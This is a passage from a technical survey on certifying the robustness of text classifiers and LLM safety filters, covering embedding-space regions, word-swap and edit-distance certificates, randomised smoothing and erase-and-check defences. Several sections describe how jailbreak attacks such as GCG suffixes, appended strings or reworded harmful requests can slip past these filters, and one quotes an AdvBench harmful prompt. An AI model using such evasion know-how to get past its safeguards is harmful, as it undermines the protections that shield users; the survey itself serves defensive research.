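Even with an ε of 0.05, the corners of the cube can be nearly as far from the original sentence's embedding as an unrelated sentence's embedding would be. Take an embedding with 768 dimensions and a length of 1, which are common choices. At a corner, all 768 coordinates have changed by 0.05, so the distance from the centre is 0.05 × √768 ≈ 1.39. The unit vectors of two unrelated sentences, at right angles to each other, are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart.

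This happens because the length of 1 is spread over so many coordinates. A typical coordinate has a magnitude of only about 0.036, so a change of 0.05 is enough to reverse its sign. The cube can contain unit vectors whose cosine similarity to the original is as low as 0.04, whereas a ball with the same ε contains only unit vectors with a similarity of at least 0.998.

| Dimensions | Centre to corner, ε = 0.05 | Centre to corner, ε = 0.005 |
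|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.27 | 0.027 |
| 384 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| 768 | 1.39 | 0.139 |

The corners also don't have to correspond to sentences. The cube has 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, or about 10²³¹, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. So almost no corner can be the embedding of a 20-token prompt, even if we count gibberish.

A verifier must check that the property holds at every vector in the region, including those that no text produces. If the property fails at one of these vectors, the verifier correctly reports a counterexample, but there may be no sentence a user could type to trigger the failure.

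### An experiment on robot questions and medical queries

Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) argued in *ANTONIO* that drawing balls around sentence embeddings, as is done for images, is mathematically sound but "pragmatically useless", because balls small enough to verify are unlikely to contain the embedding of any new sentence. They also released a Python library of the same name that rewords sentences, embeds them, draws regions around the embeddings and passes the regions to existing verifiers. Their 2025 journal paper uses the library to measure the problem on two datasets.

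The first is the robot-question dataset of Gros and colleagues, in a version with 6,800 sentences. Half are questions that a chatbot should answer by disclosing that it is a machine, including 680 ambiguous ones that, as a precaution, Casadio and colleagues counted as genuine. The second has 2,917 queries, 1,417 of them medical. Here the aim is to recognise medical queries so that a chatbot can avoid giving advice.

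Sentence-BERT, an embedding model, turned each sentence into 384 numbers, which a standard statistical method reduced to 30. A small network with layers of 128 and 2 neurons then used these 30 numbers to classify the sentence. It classified about 94% of the test sentences correctly on both datasets. Two verifiers, ERAN, which is fast but incomplete, and Marabou, which is complete, checked only this network.

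Casadio and colleagues drew cubes around the genuine questions in the training data, 3,400 for robots and 989 for medicine. They also drew what they call semantic regions. For these, they first made altered versions of each sentence:

- Character changes add, delete, replace, swap or repeat a letter, as in "Are you a rboot?"
- Word changes delete, repeat or reorder words, negate the verb, or change its tense or number, as in "Can u tell me if you are chatbot a?"
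- Sentence changes come from Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites whole sentences.

They then drew a rotated box around the embeddings of the original and its altered versions. For comparison, they drew one large box around all the genuine questions in each dataset and shrank it until it excluded all other training sentences.

They report two main measures. Verifiability is the share of regions in which the verifier proves that the classifier always gives the right label. Generalisability is the share of newly generated rewordings whose embeddings fall inside the regions, out of 144,500 robot questions and 11,209 medical queries. These are the results before any special training, with a dash where the paper gives no figure:

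| Regions | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | Rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| Robot: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot: boxes around word changes | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Robot: one large box | 0.00% | – | 50.91% |
| Medical: cubes, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
| Medical: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
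| Medical: boxes around Polyjuice rewrites | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| Medical: one large box | 0.00% | – | 37.13% |

Larger cubes contained more of the rewordings but were harder to verify. With ε = 0.005, ERAN verified 97.86% of the medical cubes, but together they contained only 10 of the 11,209 rewordings, so reporting only the verification rate would be very misleading. With ε = 0.05, the cubes contained more than a quarter of the rewordings, but ERAN could verify only one cube in twenty.

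The semantic regions did better on both measures. For robot questions, the word-change boxes have about the same average volume as the larger cubes, yet Marabou verified more than six times as many of them, and they contained more rewordings. The shape of a region therefore matters as well as its size. The word-change boxes contain nearly half of the rewordings even though they take up only about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the space spanned by the training data. Rewordings evidently stay close to their originals, at least when they are typos and small word changes.

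But the 47.67% doesn't measure how much a guarantee would cover, because it counts rewordings in all the boxes, including those that no verifier could verify. The one large box scores 50.91% on this measure without any proof. If verified boxes contained a typical share of the rewordings, the guarantee would cover about 11.69% × 47.67% ≈ 5.6% of them. The same estimate gives 1.7% for the small robot cubes and 0.7% for the larger ones. The real figures may be lower, since verified boxes are probably smaller than average.

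### Training the classifier to fit the regions

Developers can also change the classifier to make more regions verifiable. Casadio and colleagues compared two ways to do this. Data augmentation, the simpler method, adds the altered sentences to the training data. Adversarial training searches each region for the vector that the classifier handles worst and trains on that vector. The search starts at a sentence's embedding, moves each coordinate in the direction that increases the classifier's error, moves back into the region if it has left, and repeats. Because a box can be wider along some coordinates than others, Casadio and colleagues gave each coordinate its own step size.

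Data augmentation didn't help much and sometimes did harm. With word changes added to the training data, Marabou verified 11.30% of the word-change boxes for robot questions, slightly fewer than before. For medical queries, adding Polyjuice rewrites reduced the verified share of the Polyjuice boxes from 61.57% to 38.22%. Adversarial training in the semantic regions raised the verified share to 45.12% for robot questions and 82.24% for medical queries, and lowered test accuracy by only about one percentage point.

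Casadio and colleagues attribute the success of this training to its use of semantic regions. Their results support this only in part, because a classifier trained adversarially on plain cubes with ε = 0.05 achieved most of the improvement on the word-change boxes for robot questions, reaching 41.93%. The semantic regions made a bigger difference in other cases, such as the medical Polyjuice boxes, where training on cubes reached only 66.22%.

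The choice of verifier mattered about as much as the training. α,β-CROWN, the strongest tool in the 2024 verification competition, verified 88.41% of the Polyjuice boxes on the best medical classifier, compared with 82.24% for Marabou and 57.36% for ERAN. CORA verified 29.10% with boxes and 55.73% with zonotopes. Some of the unverified regions therefore probably satisfied the property, but the weaker tools couldn't prove it.

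### When the wrong sentence is inside

Even a verified region can contain sentences with the wrong meaning. For example, Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, a LLaMA-based chatbot, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One of its answers, "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", no longer asks whether the listener is human.

This rephrasing could end up in a verified region in two ways. The embedding model might place it close to the original because both are about enjoying conversation, or the developer might include it among the rewordings that define the box, which guarantees that it is inside. In both cases, the verifier correctly proves that the classifier will treat the rephrasing as a question about being a robot, even though that classification is wrong.

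Vicuna often made such changes. Two annotators checked 50 of its rewordings from the robot dataset and judged the original label still correct for 78% and 70% of them. Casadio and colleagues tried to remove bad rewordings by keeping only those whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.6 to the original. This removed a third of Vicuna's rewordings of genuine robot questions. But the filter uses the same embedding model that places sentences in the regions, so it can't remove a bad rewording that the model wrongly places close to the original.

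To measure the damage, they introduced the embedding error, which is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class. They drew new boxes around a mixture of character changes, word changes and Vicuna rewordings, trained classifiers on them, and ran Marabou. The table shows the results with Sentence-BERT:

| Classifier and boxes | Regions verified | Rewordings in verified regions | Regions with a wrong sentence |
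|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, ordinary training | 2.56% | 2.85% | 1 of 3,400 |
| Robot, adversarial training | 15.92% | 19.00% | 1 of 3,400 |
| Robot, adversarial training, filtered | 21.89% | 21.65% | 3 of 3,400 |
| Medical, ordinary training | 58.71% | 58.82% | 0 of 989 |
| Medical, adversarial training | 70.61% | 70.05% | 0 of 989 |
| Medical, adversarial training, filtered | 73.47% | 70.60% | 0 of 989 |

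The highest embedding error is 3 in 3,400, or 0.09%, which probably understates the problem a little. The first two robot classifiers share the same boxes but have different counts of wrong sentences, which suggests that the count includes only verified boxes. With filtering, there were about 744 verified boxes, so the rate among them is closer to 0.4%, which is still low. Some of the wrong sentences were near misses, such as "You a chump", an altered version of "Are you a chump?", and a few may reflect labelling errors in the dataset.

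Casadio and colleagues tested about 40,000 sentences that weren't robot questions, so the regions may contain other wrong sentences that they didn't test. They also note that the consequences of a wrong sentence depend on what the region is for. In a region meant for robot questions, it makes the chatbot announce that it is a machine when nobody asked, while in a region meant for safe requests, it could be a dangerous request that the developer has certified as safe.

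The coverage figures deserve more caution. In every row, the share of rewordings in verified regions is close to the share of regions verified. We would expect this if the counted rewordings were mostly the ones that defined the boxes, since each of those automatically lies in its own box. The paper uses the same notation for both sets, which also suggests this overlap. If so, the 21.65% and 70.60% are weak evidence of how well the regions cover wordings the developer hadn't already collected. Even if the rewordings were new, they wouldn't show how well the regions cover questions real customers would think of, because a program made them from sentences in the dataset.

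Replacing Sentence-BERT, which has 22 million parameters, with a 2.7-billion-parameter embedding model didn't help. The verified share reached only 11.63% for robot questions and 24.92% for medical queries after adversarial training and filtering. The larger model's regions had far greater volumes, which made them harder to verify.

### What the proof covers in a complete chatbot

The verified network has only a few thousand parameters and generates no text. Casadio and colleagues propose to use it as a filter in front of a large language model. If the filter recognises a robot question, a simple rule-based program sends a fixed reply, and otherwise the language model answers as usual. Write E for the embedding step, N for the small classifier and R for a verified region. The proof then establishes the following about the whole chatbot:

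> for every message x, if E(x) is in R, the chatbot sends the fixed reply.

This is a worst-case guarantee about text. It doesn't depend on the large language model, which can be any size, because messages in R never reach it. The embedding model doesn't need to be verified either, as long as the deployed chatbot uses exactly the version of E that the developer used to draw the regions. Membership in the set is also exact.

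But the developer wanted a guarantee that the chatbot sends the fixed reply to every message x that asks whether it is a machine. For the proof to establish this, we would need to know that every such message lands in a verified region. Nobody has proved that, and the low coverage figures suggest it is false. People also can't easily check what a region includes, because there is no way to run the embedding model backwards and list the sentences. Even if the proof is correct, an attacker can succeed by finding a wording that lands outside R and that the classifier misses.

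Casadio and colleagues suggest that the deployed filter could use both the verified regions and the classifier. Adding the regions would never catch an extra question, because the verifier has proved that the classifier already recognises everything in them. The proof is useful before deployment, because it rules out failures on wordings in R that nobody has thought to test. If R contains few such wordings, the developer learns little more from the proof than from test-set accuracy.

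The adversarial training that makes regions verifiable can still improve the filter itself. On altered versions of the test sentences, the share of robot questions that the classifier recognised rose from 71.86% to 94.66%. False alarms also increased, and the share of its detections that were correct fell from 94.77% to 81.25%. These are ordinary test results that include questions outside the verified regions.

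A filter works for properties that a fixed reply can satisfy. It can't guarantee that a hospital chatbot's own answers never recommend a lethal dose unless the hospital diverts every message that might lead to such an answer. To prove anything about the answers themselves, a verifier would have to analyse the large model.

### Attempts to verify larger models

Language models are still far too large to verify. Casadio and colleagues put the limit for the verifier α,β-CROWN at tens of millions of parameters, while BERT has about 110 million and current language models have billions or more. Casadio and colleagues think verifiers may never catch up with the growth of language models, so they recommend verifying a small filter instead.

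*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improves on the linear bounds for transformers from Shi and colleagues. For a product xy where both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the upper bound of Shi and colleagues reduces to x. But y is also a valid upper bound, and it is much tighter when x = 1 and y = 0, because the true product is 0. Using both bounds at every multiplication would make the number of cases grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues instead use a weighted average, (1 − α)x + αy, which is valid for any α between 0 and 1. They adjust the α for each multiplication, much as one trains a network, until the proof succeeds or the search ends without one.

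They tested this on review classifiers with up to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. The improvement grew with depth. It was negligible or small with one layer, but with six the certified radius was up to 3.6 times that of the older method. On TinyBERT, the radius was up to about 2.7 times as large. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) continues this line of work.

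These classifiers are deeper than those of 2020, but the input set is still a ball around the embedding of a single word, and the output is still one label for a review. Even a chatbot of the same size would be harder to verify, because it generates its answer token by token.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a certified ball can relieve concern about attacks that swap in synonyms. This is true for any synonym whose embedding lies inside the ball. But they evaluate their method by certified radius and running time, not by how many synonyms the ball contains, and a ball with 3.6 times the radius may still contain only the word at its centre.

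## What is guaranteed when the set is built from word swaps and small edits?

A developer can avoid the embedding gap by defining the set on the text itself, for example as every text within two word changes of "Are you a machine?" A program can then decide exactly whether a text is a member, and every member is something a person could type. These sets are usually too large to check one text at a time, but researchers can prove a property for all members at once in two main ways. The proofs are most useful for long texts such as emails, because in a short question one changed word can reverse the meaning and an ordinary paraphrase may change nearly every word.

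### Swap lists, typos and rules

The simplest such set gives each word a list of permitted substitutes. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, write S(x, i) for the list at position i of a text x. The list always includes the original word, and the set contains every text that takes one word from each list:

> B(x) = { x̃ : x̃ᵢ is in S(x, i) for every position i }

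If a sentence has 20 words and each has eight substitutes, every position has nine choices, which gives 9²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ sentences. Checking a billion of them a second would take about 385 years. Jia and colleagues counted a median of 10³¹ variants and a maximum of 10²⁷¹ for IMDB film reviews.

Jia and colleagues adapted their word lists from an earlier attack on classifiers, whose outputs human judges had found similar to the original texts. The candidates for each word are its eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart. A language model then removes swaps that make the text much less probable. The earlier attack changed one word at a time and recomputed the lists after each change, so one swap could change which others were allowed. Jia and colleagues call this a "hard-to-define attack surface". They instead base each list on the original text, which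 makes it easy to check whether a given text is in the set.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allow at most δ words or characters to change. Their example is the sentence "you 've seen them a million times", with up to three typos that each replace a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard. They count 2,951 variants, which is the total if each of the sentence's 26 letters has one permitted replacement (26 variants with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three). With four permitted neighbours for each letter, the total would be 171,704. Defining the set exactly therefore requires specifying which neighbours can replace each letter, as well as the maximum number of typos.

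A developer can also write the rules as small programs. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) pairs each transformation T with the maximum number of times it may be applied. If T swaps two adjacent characters, the specification (T, 2) allows up to two such swaps. The set is always finite, and in this example its size grows with the square of the text's length. Rules like these can encode what a developer knows about real users, but someone has to think of each rule first. For example, one rule that shortens "are" to "r" and "you" to "u", and another that exchanges "a" and "an", would turn "are you a machine" into "r u an machine", which the best classifier of Gros and colleagues misclassified.

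### Enclosing the substitutes in a box

Jia and colleagues prove a property for all of B(x) by looking up the embedding of every word in a list, drawing the smallest box around those embeddings, and using interval bound propagation to carry the box's ranges through the network.

Suppose "good", "great" and "fine" have the embeddings (1, 4), (2, 3) and (3, 5). In the box, the first coordinate a ranges from 1 to 3 and the second coordinate b from 3 to 5. Over this box, a neuron that computes 2a − b has a minimum of 2·1 − 5 = −3 and a maximum of 2·3 − 3 = 3. The three words give −2, 1 and 1. The bounds are correct but too wide, because the box has corners such as (3, 3) where there is no word.

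The verifier does this for every position in the text and continues through the remaining layers. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for any other label, the classifier gives the correct label to every text in B(x).

Jia and colleagues trained small networks to keep these bounds narrow, partly by letting the networks reshape the embeddings so that each group of substitutes fitted its box better. Their models classified 75% of IMDB reviews correctly when an attack program searched for the most damaging swaps. Accuracy under attack was 12% for an ordinarily trained model and 41% for one trained on extra examples with swapped words.

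A box at each position suits a set in which every word may change at once. When at most δ words may change, the boxes are looser than necessary, because together they still include texts in which every word has changed. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues use a tighter shape. Its corners are the original text x and, for each text p that differs from x by one change, the point x + δ(p − x), which is δ times as far from x as p is. With δ = 2, a text that combines the changes in p₁ and p₂ has the embedding x + (p₁ − x) + (p₂ − x). The shape contains this point because it is the midpoint between the corners for p₁ and p₂.

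Both methods work only for shallow networks. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* that interval bounds on BERT were too loose to certify anything, because their width grows exponentially with depth. They instead used a form of randomised smoothing, which doesn't analyse the network's layers, and certified the correct label against word substitutions for 76% of IMDB reviews and 91% of Yelp reviews.

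### Voting over damaged copies

Randomised smoothing turns an existing classifier f into a more stable one, g. In the word-deletion version, g removes each word of a text with probability ψ and runs f on what remains. It repeats this thousands of times and returns the label f gave most often.

The proof compares the original text with a version in which an attacker has replaced r words:

1. Apply the same random deletions to both texts.
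2. With probability ψʳ, the deletions remove all r replaced words. The remaining texts are then identical, so f gives them the same label.
3. In the worst case, the attacker wins every other vote. If the correct label received a share p of the votes on the original text, it therefore receives at least p − (1 − ψʳ) on the altered one.
4. With two possible labels, the majority can't change as long as this number is above one half.

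The largest r that passes the last step is the certified radius. Insertions and deletions do less damage than replacements under the same kind of bound, so the radius covers any mixture of up to r insertions, deletions and replacements. This gives the following radii when ψ is 0.9:

| Votes for the correct label | Certified radius in words |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 |
| 95% | 5 |
| 90% | 4 |
| 80% | 3 |
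| 70% | 2 |
| 60% | 0 |

Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than six words at this deletion rate. If ψ is one half or less, the vote can't certify any, because the attacker's word remains in at least half the copies. A higher ψ gives larger radii but leaves less text in f's input, so accuracy tends to fall.

The argument treats f as a black box, so f can be a model of any size, but certifying each text takes thousands of runs. Because g only estimates p from a sample, usually with Clopper-Pearson bounds, the certificate comes with a confidence level, which limits the chance that an unlucky sample led to a wrong radius. The guarantee is still worst-case over the set of edited texts.

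### What recent methods certify

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, delete a larger share of the words in longer texts, which usually contain enough evidence to spare. They certify the set of all texts within r word insertions, deletions or replacements of the original, and place no restriction on which words the attacker adds. They tested the method on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, with 1,000 damaged copies to choose each label and 4,000 to certify it at 95% confidence:

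| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with AdaptDel | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 134 | 69.3% | 57.0% | 0.99 |
| IMDB reviews, positive or negative | 231 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.86 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.25 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.65 |

A version that tunes the deletion rate for each range of lengths raised the mean radius to 12.35 words for spam and 10.69 for news, but didn't help with reviews. For spam, the median certified set contained more than 10⁷² texts, all of which share most of their words with one email.

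The film reviews and the emails are about equally long, but the certified radius is more than twice as large for the emails. This is likely because an email contains many signs of spam, while a review's verdict may depend on a few words.

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing to GPT-3.5 through ordinary queries. A language model first shortens each text to its most important words. The method then replaces random words with synonyms, discards the variants whose embeddings fall outside the largest cluster, and takes a vote. Wang and colleagues report mean radii of 1.58 words for short film reviews, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for mathematical word problems.

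These radii apply to the shortened text. If a user changes one word of the original, the language model may keep different words when it shortens the text, and the certificate doesn't limit how many. The set is also narrower than AdaptDel's, since it allows replacements but no insertions or deletions.

The proof also has two gaps, so the reported radii are better read as estimates than as proofs. First, the bound contains a factor γ for how often an attacker's visible words change the prediction. A worst-case guarantee needs the highest possible value, but Wang and colleagues estimate γ from the unaltered text by assuming that an overlap between visible and altered words is roughly independent of the prediction. An attacker chooses words to break this assumption. At a vote share of 60%, the estimate makes the tolerated disturbance two thirds larger than it would be with γ = 1. Second, the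 proof requires the fill-in words to depend only on the words that remain visible, but synonyms depend on the hidden words they replace. In an attacked text, a hidden "awful" would lead to different synonyms from a hidden "good".

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, try to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Their set contains every prompt made by replacing at most r tokens of the user's message. The system prompt and chat formatting stay fixed, which is realistic if the attacker can't edit them. The method uses voting to decide whether the chatbot should refuse, hiding a random part of the message from the model before each vote. Because models read fragments badly, Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion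 parameters, on partly hidden messages.

With 70% of the tokens visible, the reported success rate of GCG, an automated attack that searches for strings that defeat a model's safeguards, fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The reported average certified radius was 14.6 tokens. The attack result is ordinary test evidence and could well be right, but the radius can't be, because a single replaced token is visible in 70% of the votes. In the worst case it changes all of those votes, which is enough to change the majority.

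The error is in the statement of the theorem. Let ρ be the chance that all the replaced tokens are hidden. The proof correctly requires the winning label's lead, as a share of the votes, to be greater than 2(1 − ρ). With one replaced token, ρ = 0.3, so the lead would have to be greater than 1.4, which is impossible because it can't be greater than 1. But the theorem and the algorithm use a weaker condition, 1 − 2ρ. Even under that condition, a unanimous vote from all 100,000 samples would certify at most seven replaced tokens.

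Under the correct condition, the method could certify against one changed token with 30% of the message visible, and six with 10% visible. At 10%, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped to 34.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The proof also compares only prompts of equal length, so even a correct certificate wouldn't cover a string that an attacker appends to the message.

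### Few edits can change the meaning, and paraphrases can need many

The number of edits between two short texts is a poor measure of how similar their meanings are. The table shows how many word insertions, deletions and replacements it takes to turn "Are you a machine?" into some other questions.

| Question | Word edits | Asks whether the speaker is a machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Are you a machinist? | 1 | No |
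| Aren't you a chatbot? | 2 | Yes |
| Do you like machines? | 3 | No |
| r u an machine | 3 | Yes |
| Am I speaking with a person? | 5 | Yes |

No radius separates the questions that belong in the set from those that don't, because a radius of one includes a question that doesn't belong and a radius of four leaves out one that does. Counting character edits doesn't help either, since "machinist", which doesn't belong, is three edits away and "r u an machine", which does, is five.

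Certification conflicts with accuracy when a one-word change alters the correct label. Suppose a classifier correctly recognises "Are you a machine?" and has a certified radius of one word there. The certificate guarantees that it gives the same label to "Are you a machinist?", which is a mistake. A perfect classifier would have a radius of zero at this question, and any larger radius would prove that the classifier makes errors. The same is true of a hospital chatbot that must distinguish "Can I take two of these?" from "Can I take twelve of these?"

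One or two edits are much less likely to change the correct label of a long email, so a positive radius is usually desirable. But the set still contains every possible edit of that size. If a review makes its point only two or three times, adding "not" each time, as in changing "the film is good" to "the film is not good", could reverse its meaning. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

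Swap lists have less contamination than edit distance because they can leave out "not" and "machinist", but they still have some. A list built from word vectors could include "three" as a substitute for "two", since they appear in similar contexts and aren't antonyms. Near-synonyms can be disputed too. Wang and colleagues treat it as a failure that a model changes its verdict when a review calls an airline's response "polite" instead of "thoughtful", but a reader could reasonably find "polite" less enthusiastic.

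Longer lists would cover more paraphrases, but they would also admit more wrong words, and defending against the larger set of swaps can reduce accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found this with SAFER, an earlier smoothing method that randomly swaps words for their synonyms. Its swaps linked many unrelated words, and gaining some robustness lowered its accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%.

Swap lists have worse coverage than edit distance because each substitute takes the position of the word it replaces. "Are you a robot?" can become "Are you a machine?" but not "Am I speaking with a person?" Huang, Stanforth and colleagues state that paraphrases with a different sentence structure are outside their specification. So a certificate over a swap list can be good evidence that nobody will fool the classifier with those swaps, but it doesn't cover most rewordings.

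### Adding any string to a harmful prompt

Some attackers don't care whether their changes look natural. They append apparent nonsense to a harmful request and hope that the model complies. To cover these attacks, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, define a set that limits only the number of added tokens. Given a harmful prompt P and a limit d, the set contains P followed by any string α of at most d tokens. Even with d = 20, the set for a single P is far too large to test one prompt at a time.

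Erase-and-check needs only 21 checks to cover every added suffix of up to 20 tokens. It runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt with its last token erased, then with its last two erased, and so on up to 20. If the filter flags any of these texts as harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt.

The proof is short. If α has seven tokens, erasing the last seven leaves exactly P. So if the filter flags P on its own, erase-and-check must reject P + α, whatever α contains. Kumar and colleagues state this as a theorem about averages, so that it also covers filters that behave randomly:

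> E[erase-and-check(P + α)] ≥ E[filter(P)], for every α of at most d tokens

P is drawn from a distribution H of harmful prompts, and each function returns 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe". The procedure detects attacked prompts at least as often as the filter detects the same prompts without the attack.

To certify the detection rate, a developer therefore only has to test the filter on unattacked prompts. A filter based on Meta's Llama 2 model flagged 92% of the 520 harmful prompts in the AdvBench collection. A smaller classifier, DistilBERT, flagged all 120 harmful prompts that Kumar and colleagues had kept out of its training data. A classifier that missed 1% of such prompts would still have a 30% chance of flagging all 120, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks.

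One flagged text is enough for rejection because the guarantee covers only harmful prompts. It ensures that an attacker can't make a harmful prompt pass as safe, but it doesn't stop anyone from making a safe prompt look harmful, which few users would want to do. Kumar and colleagues show that requiring a majority of the erased texts to be flagged would reduce the guarantee to at most d/2 added tokens, or ten when d is 20.

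The cost depends on where the attacker may put the added tokens. The last column gives the number of texts to check for a 15-token request with 20 added tokens, so n, the length of the whole prompt, is 35:

| Position of the added tokens | Growth in the number of checks | Texts to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | n × d | 511 |
| Scattered anywhere | nᵈ | 29 billion |

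With scattered tokens, the DistilBERT version took 0.32 seconds per prompt for d = 2, 4.59 seconds for d = 4 and 28.11 seconds for d = 6. A faster version for strings added at the end checks a random 30% of the erased texts. It caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts in a test but has no certificate, because it may skip the one text that equals P.

Raising d also gives the filter more chances to flag a safe prompt by mistake. If it made independent errors on 1% of safe texts, 21 checks would reject 19% of safe prompts. In practice the errors overlap, and Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on partly erased safe prompts to reduce mistakes. When the filter checked for strings added at the end, DistilBERT accepted at least 98% of safe prompts and Llama 2 at least 97%. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any safe prompts will be accepted, so even a filter that called every text harmful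 would have a certified detection rate of 100%.

The theorem also leaves "harmful prompt" undefined. H can be any distribution, and the proof doesn't depend on its prompts being harmful. If H consisted of recipes, the theorem would still guarantee that added strings can't make the procedure flag them less often than the filter flags the recipes alone. The set defines the allowed edits exactly, but the prompts being edited are whatever someone has labelled harmful. In the experiments they come from AdvBench, whose prompts are mostly blunt instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide for making a homemade bomb". The certified 92% may not hold for requests that are harder to recognise as harmful.

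If the filter is deterministic, erase-and-check gives an exact guarantee for each prompt when the set is defined by what the filter flags instead of by what is harmful. It rejects every prompt that consists of a flagged text and at most d added tokens. But because this set depends on the filter being tested, it doesn't cover a harmful request that the filter fails to flag.

Some members of the set aren't harmful. A filter should flag "How do I build a bomb", but adding "in Minecraft" turns it into a question about a game. Erase-and-check has to reject both, because erasing "in Minecraft" leaves the original request. The guarantee requires this false alarm, and a better filter can't remove it without failing to flag the original request.

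The set also leaves out changes to P itself. If an attacker rewrites the harmful request in new words, the procedure can't recover the original by erasing text. Kumar and colleagues list such changes as future work. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of defences that screen or alter prompts, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) likewise conclude that the guarantee doesn't apply when the harm lies in the meaning of the whole prompt instead of in a removable string.

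## Can a generative model supply the set of paraphrases?

Word swaps can't produce paraphrases with a different sentence structure, but a generative model can. A developer could therefore define the input set as everything such a model produces when it varies a given input. Researchers have proved properties over such sets for images. For text, they mostly use finite lists of paraphrases that one language model writes and a judge filters. These lists are good for finding failures, but they can't support a guarantee about all paraphrases.

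### Learning a set from examples

Let G be a generator that takes an input x and a hidden variable z, a list of numbers that controls how G changes x. The generated set is:

> S(x) = { G(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

Here ‖z‖ is the length of z, and ε limits how far z can move from zero. If x is a photograph of a road, one value of z might add light fog and another heavy fog. G learns what fog looks like from examples, so nobody has to write a formula for it. The set is exactly defined once G and ε are fixed. Producing members is easy, but checking whether a given image is a member requires searching for a z that produces it.

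Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, train G on pairs of images, such as the same scene under two kinds of lighting. They ask two things of the resulting set:

- **Necessary subset:** for a real pair (x, x̃), the set S(x) contains something within a small distance δ of the changed version x̃.
- **Sufficient likelihood:** if z is drawn at random, G gives x̃ a reasonably high probability.

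The necessary subset property makes the set suitable for worst-case claims, and sufficient likelihood makes it a good source of extra training data.

Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder with three parts. The encoder takes x and x̃ and outputs a distribution over codes z that describe the change. The decoder, which becomes G, takes x and a code and is trained to reconstruct x̃. The prior network takes only x and predicts which codes are likely. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises any difference between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's.

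Together, these two pressures produce the necessary subset property. Suppose the average rebuilding error over the encoder's codes is 0.01, and a ball contains 90% of those codes. At least one code in the ball must then have an error of at most 0.01/0.9 ≈ 0.011, because otherwise the codes in the ball alone would push the average above 0.01. The encoder's codes lie close to those the prior network predicts from x alone, so a slightly larger ball around the prediction also contains this low-error code. Wong and Kolter prove a similar bound on the average error for random codes, which gives the sufficient likelihood property. However, that bound grows exponentially as the difference between the encoder and the prior network increases.

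The necessary subset property and sufficient likelihood are both mainly about coverage. A generator that could produce every possible image would satisfy the necessary subset property perfectly. It would have more trouble with sufficient likelihood, because any probability it assigns to irrelevant images is unavailable for real ones. But sufficient likelihood is an average, so a generator can satisfy it and still produce a few bad outputs.

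In one experiment, Wong and Kolter learned a set from 12 kinds of image corruption, such as fog and blur, applied to small photographs. They trained a classifier on the worst images an attack program could find in the set. It classified 90.3% of corrupted test images correctly, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training and 87.7% for training directly on corrupted images. On three kinds of corruption absent from training, it classified 89.9% correctly, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training and 85.0% for training directly on corrupted images.

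When the attack program searched the learned set with ε = 10.2, the classifier trained on that set had 55.6% accuracy, compared with 10.1% and 17.8% for the other two. This comparison favours the classifier trained on the set being searched, so the results on the three unseen corruptions are better evidence. Even at this radius, a quarter of the real corrupted images had encodings outside the ball.

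### Proving a property for every z

An attack program can miss the worst z. To rule out every failure, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, join the generator and the classifier f into one network, f(G(x, z)). The image x is fixed and the only input is z, so the input set is an ordinary ball of z values that a verifier can handle. According to the 2024 report *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, the competition's benchmarks included a joined network of this kind.

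The main technical obstacle is that image generators usually end in S-shaped functions, which keep brightness values within a fixed range. Wu and colleagues first enclose each curve between straight lines. If the verifier finds a counterexample that lies between the lines but not on the real curve, they add a bound made of two line segments to exclude it, then run the verifier again.

They tested the method on the first 100 images that a classifier got right. The table shows for how many of these the verifier proved that the label stays correct throughout the ball:

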